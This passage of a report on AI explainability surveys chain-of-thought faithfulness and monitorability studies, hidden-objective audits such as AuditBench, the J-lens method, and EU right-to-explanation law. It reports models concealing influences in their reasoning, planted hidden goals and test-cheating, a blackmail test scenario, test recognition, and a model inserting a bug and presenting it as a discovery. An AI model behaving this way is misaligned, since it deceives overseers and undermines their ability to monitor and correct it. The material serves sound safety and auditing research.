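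| What the cue told the model | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to the phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
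| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. A model's reasoning can include both his opinion and a statement that the model reached the same answer independently. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, but a judge looking for dependence may not. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 with Claude as judge, at 68.3%, and first with the other method, at 98.9%.

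DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as judge, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, the judge was more generous, or the model had changed. A single hint-test score is therefore weak evidence about a model in general. But even at 74.8%, the reasoning left out a decisive influence about one time in four.

The gap between the reasoning and the final reply matters more to someone like the refused applicant, who would probably see only the reply. In a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

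### Does an omission make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A few sentences can't list everything that influenced a network, so a model's written reasoning may leave out the hint and still describe other steps correctly.

They ran the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the cases unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those cases. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the model had been using the text. Another test made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one model, at least half the cases this test could assess contained a step that affected the answer.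 But a text can affect the answer and still hide the reason for it, as the invented cosine did.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the cue. If n of the chains led to the suggested answer and c of those mentioned the cue, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For one model and the professor cue, this reached nearly 0.9 with 16 chains. They take the increase as evidence that single chains are often just incomplete. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra chains hardly helped when the cue was a hidden tag or a visual mark.

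The figure of 0.9 could arise even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, because the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false. But the bank would send the applicant only one explanation, and at that 13% rate the explanation would probably leave out the decisive influence.

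### When the model has to write it down

Written reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it to solve the problem. If a calculation is too long for one pass through the network, the model has to write out its intermediate results. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

The researchers gave two Claude models and one Qwen model mathematics questions, each with a clue to the answer. Each model got questions it had previously answered wrong in ten out of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that were hard to guess, so a correct answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles. In one, an email contained a brainteaser and said that adding 4 to its solution would give the answer. The researchers also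 measured how well each model could decipher each clue without writing anything. Three clues they had taken from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model, so the models did not need to write about them.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient. If the clue were "7 + 8 × 2", reasoning that multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7 would pass even if it said the numbers came from a dream. When the researchers required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models often failed, even on complex clues. An investigator can therefore learn a lot from such reasoning, but can't rely on its account of where the numbers came from.

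METR also asked another model to detect clue use from the reasoning without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which the tested model had solved the problem itself. Even with such high accuracy, false alarms would far outnumber real ones if clue use were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, only about one alarm in 39 would be right. The experiment also relied on an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt could also have made the models mention clues more often than usual.

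*Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) describes a similar Google DeepMind finding that chains of thought are more faithful when the task requires them. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* extends the work to more model families. Every model followed simple hints without disclosing them more often than chance would explain. The margins ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, the latter for GPT-5.5. The models hardly followed complex hints at all. Whether a model needed to write out its reasoning depended on the model and the task, so a more capable successor may not need to write out the steps for a problem that an earlier model could solve only that way.

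### Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, but researchers can train for it directly. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give chosen weights to different attributes when making decisions, then asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between the weights the models reported and those they actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, rising to 0.74 and 0.75 after further training on accurate reports. The researchers treat as a separate question whether such training also improves reports of weights that nobody instilled, which are the ones a developer would most want to know.

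Some self-knowledge may appear without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model learned to begin its replies with arbitrary words. It then became better at answering questions about what its first word would be, although it had never seen such questions in training. The test was easy, since the model could choose only from the 50 words it had learned to use.

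An accurate report doesn't prove that a model has examined its own workings, because an outsider might have predicted the same thing from its behaviour. The stronger claim, which Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, is that with suitable prompting or training, a model can report facts about its internal processing that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Researchers can test this by training a second model to explain the first and comparing their explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) made this comparison and found that models explained their own internal features better than other models did.

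*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to architecture. A model's internal activity is already in the form that its own layers process, while another model has to learn to translate it. The source of the advantage hardly matters to a developer if the reports are accurate, but it is a reason not to assume that a model trained to report on some features has a general ability to observe itself. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence from 2026 against such an ability. Models predicted the randomness of their own word choices no better than they predicted that of other models, and researchers could pass standard tests of self-description without access to the internals described.

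Training can also teach a model to give accurate reports of its decisions without drawing on the calculations behind them. Suppose the bank trains its model to report how much debt counted in each decision. The model could learn to write "debt counted heavily" whenever the file lists large loans. If a fault later made the model ignore debt, it would still write the same report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this problem after ordinary fine-tuning. The remedy was to alter the model's internal state during training, so that it could give the right report only by using that state. This worked for simple signals, though those in later layers were harder to report, and the reasons for refusing a loan are much more complex.

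Some developers avoid asking the model for its reasons. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) have a language model judge summaries by answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A set of decision trees turns the answers into a score, and exact Shapley values show how much each answer contributed. A person can check each answer against the summary, though the method doesn't explain why the language model gave that answer.

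### What OpenAI reports about its newest model

Developers of advanced models monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. They call a model monitorable if its reasoning lets an observer detect what it is doing, even if the text isn't a complete account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information.

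OpenAI adds that the concern rests largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. However, the model's longer technical report, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also records decreases in monitorability without such instructions, on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the report's description of the overall decline as "substantial".

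A model can misbehave less often and also reveal less when it does. Outsiders can't easily check either, because users of the newest commercial models usually see only a summary of the reasoning. In a mid-2025 paper, researchers including some from OpenAI described monitoring models' chains of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI still aims to preserve this kind of monitoring, but now says the results for Astra make it important to develop ways of auditing models that don't depend on it.

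## Can explanations show that a model's values are aligned?

Explanations can help reveal an unwanted goal in a model, but no current method can show that a model has none. Saying that a model's values are aligned means that it will act acceptably in situations nobody has tried yet, including ones where it has more power or less supervision than in any test. It also means that the model has no unwanted goals, including any that would stay hidden until it had a chance to pursue them.

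Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve loans, and training has left the model with a tendency to favour employees of the company that built it. If none of the bank's 3,000 test applications comes from such an employee, all 3,000 explanations can correctly attribute the decisions to income and debt without revealing the tendency.

Test results alone have a similar limit. If a model misbehaves in a share p of situations, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%, so a clean result is good evidence that the model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 cases. Over a million applications, that still allows nearly 1,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and this assumption fails if the model detects tests and behaves better in them.

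Finding a fault is much easier than certifying that there is none. One bad decision disproves the claim that a model always acts well, but proving it from good decisions would require testing every possible input. An explanation could help with certification only if people could use it to predict how the model would act on untried inputs. Lee and colleagues likewise say that claims about a model's internals should make it possible to predict which kinds of input will cause trouble before anyone has seen the failure.

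### Why behaviour doesn't settle what an agent wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not reveal its values to an observer who makes no assumptions about how rational the agent is. They studied machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent.

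They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, neither of which anyone can observe. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which is what the agent does in every situation. An observer who sees π wants to find the pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

For example, suppose a lending agent approves good applicants and refuses bad ones from Monday to Thursday, but approves everyone on Fridays. At least four pairs fit this behaviour exactly.

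| What the agent values | How it chooses | What a flawless agent with those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Loans for good applicants only | Well, but carelessly on Fridays | Refuse poor applicants on Fridays too |
| Exactly what it does now | Always the best action | Carry on as now |
| The opposite of everything it does now | Always the worst action | Reverse every decision |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine, whatever its values | Anything |

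Nothing in the agent's behaviour favours the first row, though most people would choose it. More observation can't help, because all four rows predict the same behaviour in every case. Any reward function is compatible with any policy π, because a planner could ignore its reward function and always produce π.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's values, for instance by building a better version of the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the builder chooses, there is a possible reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

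When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. For the last three rows of the table, the program needs little more than a description of the behaviour and a short instruction, such as "always choose the best action". For the first row, it must also specify when the agent makes mistakes and how large they are. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing in the first row gives another pair with the same behaviour and takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible set of values from its exact opposite.

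There is a proof that the strange pairs are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but the claim that the sensible pair is more complicated is a conjecture supported by examples from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would have to include the size of every such bias.

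People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

An observer who knew what an agent would do in every situation could judge whether it was safe without knowing its values. But auditors see only a sample of a model's behaviour, and they want to know its values so that they can predict the rest. The theorem shows that they can't infer those values from the sample without assuming something about how the model chooses.

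Access to a model's internals provides evidence that the theorem leaves out, because two networks can behave identically but calculate differently. If the lending agent's internal activity on Fridays included a correct prediction that an applicant would not repay, and later layers failed to use it, that would be evidence that Friday approvals are mistakes. But the weights aren't labeled, so auditors would still have to decide which parts of the network count as a goal and which count as the means of pursuing it. A goal that is inactive in every test may also leave no trace in the activity they examine.

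### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept in a network's internal activity. To build one for deception, a researcher runs the network on texts labelled honest or deceptive and records the activity h of one layer each time. The researcher then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

close to 1 for the deceptive texts and close to 0 for the honest ones. Suppose a layer has two units, and the best fit is w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A new text that produces the activity (1.5, 0.5) gets 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p is 0.88 and the probe classes the text as probably deceptive. Real layers have thousands of units, but the calculation is equally simple.

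A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but Madsen and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the model uses it. The bank's model might store an applicant's district only because it has to print the address on a letter, and a probe could still read the district perfectly. To find out whether the district affects decisions, the researcher has to change the activity along the direction w and see whether the decisions change.

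Probes also need labelled examples, and nobody has a labelled collection of goals that a model has successfully hidden. Researchers can easily collect texts in which the model plays a liar on request, but a probe trained on them may detect talk of lying rather than the model's own deception.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of second network used in the SHAP experiment described earlier, looks for concepts without labels. It learns to rewrite a layer's activity h as a sum of a few features from a long list. In a common version, it computes

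f = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + c,

where f contains the strength of each feature, each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "loans" or "secrecy".

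Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the list contains the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C reconstruct the activations exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours 5C. The penalty only selects for economy, though, and the network might well calculate with A and B separately. Madsen and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a feature can reconstruct an activation without being a unit that the network's computation uses.

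Nobody has a list of a large network's true features to compare with those a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says this is why it is hard to tell whether SAEs find meaningful features at all. Lee and colleagues add that the features an SAE finds depend on the texts used to train it. An SAE trained on ordinary conversations could therefore lack a feature for a situation that matters to an auditor.

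Researchers can avoid these difficulties by testing whether SAEs help with a practical task. A Google DeepMind team did this in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in user requests that differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team deprioritised fundamental SAE research for the time being.

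Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs initially looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by two of the same researchers, adds that probes built on SAE features don't consistently beat other probes even in difficult conditions, where they might have been expected to help.

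These results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect something that researchers can already describe and label, but weaker evidence against using them to find a goal that nobody has thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

### A hidden objective for auditors to find

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to find an unwanted goal by training one into a model and concealing it from them. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic systems that rate a model's answers during training. They used invented documents to teach it that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to write answers that fit these biases, and the researchers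 then trained it not to disclose this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found it. Their methods included SAEs, conversations designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

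The result is encouraging because the teams found a goal that the model had learned to hide. It doesn't show that reading the model's internals was necessary, since the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents about the biases the model was exploiting. If a goal arose by accident in training, auditors might have no such documents.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) mention another such exercise, in which teams with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They add that human audits are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Their benchmark uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can run the same audit many times with different tools.

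### Do internal tools beat clever prompting?

AuditBench contains 56 models, all based on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, or passing programming tests by writing in the expected answers.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on thousands of conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess. The milder version of this training showed the model examples of evasive answers, and the harsher version also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession, there were 56 models in total.

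The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers gave it one other tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
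| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making it write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the auditor writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
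| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model and rely on the fact that a model trained to hide something as an assistant may reveal it in another role. For example, when the auditor had one model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared the feedback that people from different laboratories received and discovered the favouritism. The auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. None of the tools that read or change internal activity helped the auditor find this behaviour.

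Those tools did help with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped with one model, which was sceptical about laws to regulate AI. Ordinary chat revealed this scepticism in only one of 16 audits. SAE features connected with regulation and criticism of governments led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in eight. But with two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

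Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model was writing the expected answers into its code. Pushing models towards honesty hurt the audits, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted effort on them. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

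For certification, the failures matter more than the successes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit that would find such a goal 58% of the time finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%.

The AuditBench models that were hardest to audit had learned from conversations and were trained more harshly against confessing. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. At that success rate, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance of a hidden goal only from 10% to 8%.

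Real audits could be harder still, because the auditor in these experiments knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, easily interpreted part of a network, while a goal that developed throughout training might be spread more widely.

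### Words that a model is ready to say

A newer method looks for concepts that a model has in its internal activity but doesn't mention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As a language model processes each token, its layers update a long row of numbers, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word. The J-lens estimates how a slight change to the row at a middle layer would change the row at the last layer. For layer ℓ, the estimate is

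J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

taken over 1,000 texts and over the current and later positions in each text. To read the activity h_ℓ at some point in a conversation, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ, applies the model's own final step and lists the words with the highest scores. These are words that the activity tends to make the model say sooner or later, even if the model doesn't say them in this conversation. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labelled examples, and unlike an SAE, it needs no second network.

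Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. An older method, which applies the model's final step directly to the middle layers, found neither word there.

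In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the readings included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's activity. After that, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

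This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test, a possibility that weakens evidence from behaviour. The model also refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, cautions that the change may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "test" (in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Whether a model writes such words can itself affect what it does next.

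Developers also use internal evidence to investigate incidents in pre-release audits. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes a test in which the model received invented search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead reported progress that it had made up. The J-lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at that point, which suggests that the model took the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

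In the audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, decided to insert one and presented it as a discovery. The J-lens gave "panic" at the moment of the decision and "fake" as the model began to insert the bug. Such readings help explain why a model did something suspicious in a particular case. They are local explanations, so a collection of them has the same limit as the bank's 3,000 explanations.

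Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that their method, the J-lens, is sufficient to monitor a model's alignment. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists words without showing how they are related. More seriously, their experiments indicate that well-practised calculations can bypass the activity the J-lens reads. A harmful habit might also bypass it if training had reinforced the habit often enough.

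An AI auditor also used the J-lens to judge 18 claims about what had happened inside Opus 4.6 in six conversations. It did modestly better with the J-lens than with SAEs on four claims and worse on one. With a more computationally demanding method that translates internal activity into sentences, it did about as well as with the J-lens on four conversations and much better on the other two. But that method also supplied the answers counted as correct, so the test measures agreement between tools more than accuracy.

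### Can interpretability provide assurance?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that interpretability could help test whether a model is aligned. He compared alignment methods to training data, and interpretability to the separate data used to test a model. A developer would first train a model to behave well, then look inside it for signs of deception or power-seeking. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

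Like test data, a model's internal readings are informative only if nobody has trained the model on them, and a developer who keeps adjusting a model until its readings look good has in effect done so. Gurnee and colleagues show that training can change these readings. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its J-lens readings during ordinary tasks, when nobody interrupted it. In this case the model's behaviour improved too, but a developer who had trained on the readings could no longer use them as an independent check.

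Nanda argued the opposite in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks that no known approach, including interpretability, can be relied on to catch a deceptive model, and that interpretability should be one of several layers of protection. He applies this view in his review of the J-lens, a method he admires. He and two colleagues reproduced many of its results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic experiments, possibly because they made errors or because the model was weaker.

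Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses that an auditor must then test in other ways. He expects many false positives and doesn't think it will flag everything important, but adds that practically no existing interpretability method meets that standard. He was impressed that it found "reward" and "bias" in the model with the hidden objective. However, he suspects that planting a behaviour can make a model represent the subject of its training all the time, which would make naturally arising goals harder to see by comparison.

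He also sees methods for examining a model's internals as a backup to reading its chain of thought, because more capable models could do more of the worrying reasoning without writing it down.

Several checks protect better than one if they fail in different cases. Suppose two checks each catch 60% of hidden goals. If their failures are unrelated, both miss a goal 16% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they fail on the same models, both miss it 40% of the time, and the second check adds nothing. In AuditBench, the harsher training against confession made most of the tools less effective at once, which gives some reason to worry that their failures are related.

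The evidence so far favours Nanda's position. Internal methods have found planted goals and explained odd behaviour, so they are worth using. But nearly every tool failed most of the time on the hardest models in AuditBench, and nobody yet knows how often the newer methods raise false alarms. These results don't refute Amodei's goal, which concerns what research might achieve, but they do mean that a developer can't currently offer a clean internal audit as proof of good values.

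Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that the limits are permanent. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. Any account of a huge network that is short enough to follow leaves something out, so nobody is likely to understand everything such a network does.

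Some properties of a network can be verified even if nobody can follow its calculations. In the two-unit credit network at the start of this report, the first unit raises the score and the second lowers it. Income has a positive weight in the first and a negative weight in the second, so a higher income can never reduce anyone's score. This proof covers every possible applicant, tested or not, and doesn't require following the calculation for any of them. Such proofs are much harder for large networks. Proving that a network has no unwanted goals presents a further difficulty, because nobody has yet stated that property as a condition on the network's weights.

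## Does European law give people a right to an explanation?

European law gives people a right to an explanation when a computer makes a serious decision about them without real human involvement. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers disputed whether the GDPR contained such a right until 2025, when the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed that it did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a refused phone contract. Newer laws on consumer credit and AI also cover decisions in which a person has the final say, but the right in the AI Act will probably have no effect before December 2027.

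### What the GDPR provides

Under the GDPR, the refused loan applicant is a data subject, the person whose data an organisation uses. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use that data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. A bank may still automate that decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

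Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to give her certain information even if she doesn't ask, whether it got her data from her or from someone else. Article 15 lets her request information herself, including after a decision. If the bank makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, all three articles entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for her.

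None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, which lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the safeguards that should apply. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

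### The dispute over the missing word

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They told machine learning researchers that the new law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would have to show at least how inputs relate to predictions. A loan applicant could then find out which features mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority made approval less likely.

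Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two of the three researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations, disagreed. They published *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist…* (2017) with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. A bank could tell every applicant that its model considers income and debt without telling a rejected applicant why it refused her. They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind, and called this a right to be informed.

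They had good textual arguments. The European Parliament's draft had included an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text moved it to the recital, which looked deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before there is a decision to explain. A person can use Article 15 after a decision, but its wording is the same, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", so they thought it should have the same meaning. They didn't welcome this conclusion, and suggested changes to the law that would create a real right to an explanation.

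Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and should be enough for her to use her other rights. For example, an applicant can't do much with her right to contest a refusal if she doesn't know why the bank refused her.

Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining the system could be neatly separated from explaining the decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a full description of the model, together with an applicant's data, also explains her result. In the small credit model from earlier, anyone who has the formula and the applicant's file can see why she scored 20.

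Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé similarly argued in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists…* (2017) that the GDPR's articles, read together, give people a right to "legibility", the ability to understand both their data and how an algorithm uses it. They also argued that a company shouldn't escape Article 22 by having an employee approve the computer's decisions without really considering them.

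Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale focused more on whether the right would help people than on whether it existed. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy". Privacy law already expects people to protect themselves by reading long notices and giving or refusing consent, though most lack the time and expertise. A right to an explanation could repeat this mistake. It would also do little about discrimination that shows up only across many decisions, as with the bank in the earlier example that favoured one part of the city. Edwards and Veale placed more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess risky systems in advance, certification schemes and the right to have data erased.

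The textual case against a right to an explanation was stronger than its critics sometimes allowed, because the drafters had removed the explanation from Article 22. But Article 15 has to be useful to the person who invokes it, and it is hard to see how general information would help someone who has already been refused and wants to challenge the decision. The Court of Justice later took much the same view.

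### A credit score can be a decision

The Court first had to deal with companies that produce a score but leave the final decision to someone else. *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21, December 2023) concerned Germany's best-known credit agency, which scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

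If the Court had accepted this, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

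The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company must qualify for one of its exceptions before automating a significant decision, even if nobody has objected.

After this judgment, a bank and a credit agency can't avoid Article 22 just by dividing the work between them. But the Court didn't say how often a bank may depart from the scores before it no longer draws strongly on them. If loan officers overrule one score in five, it's open to argument whether the bank still does.

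### The ten-euro phone contract

Case C-203/22, which settled the dispute over explanations, began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by what is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which indicated that she couldn't be expected to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything it hadn't already told her. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which wasn't enough for her to understand how it had calculated her score.

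That ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then sued the city. To enforce the ruling, the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what the company owed her, so it appointed an expert. The expert listed this minimum:

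- the personal data that the company had used to form its factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that she had received for each factor;
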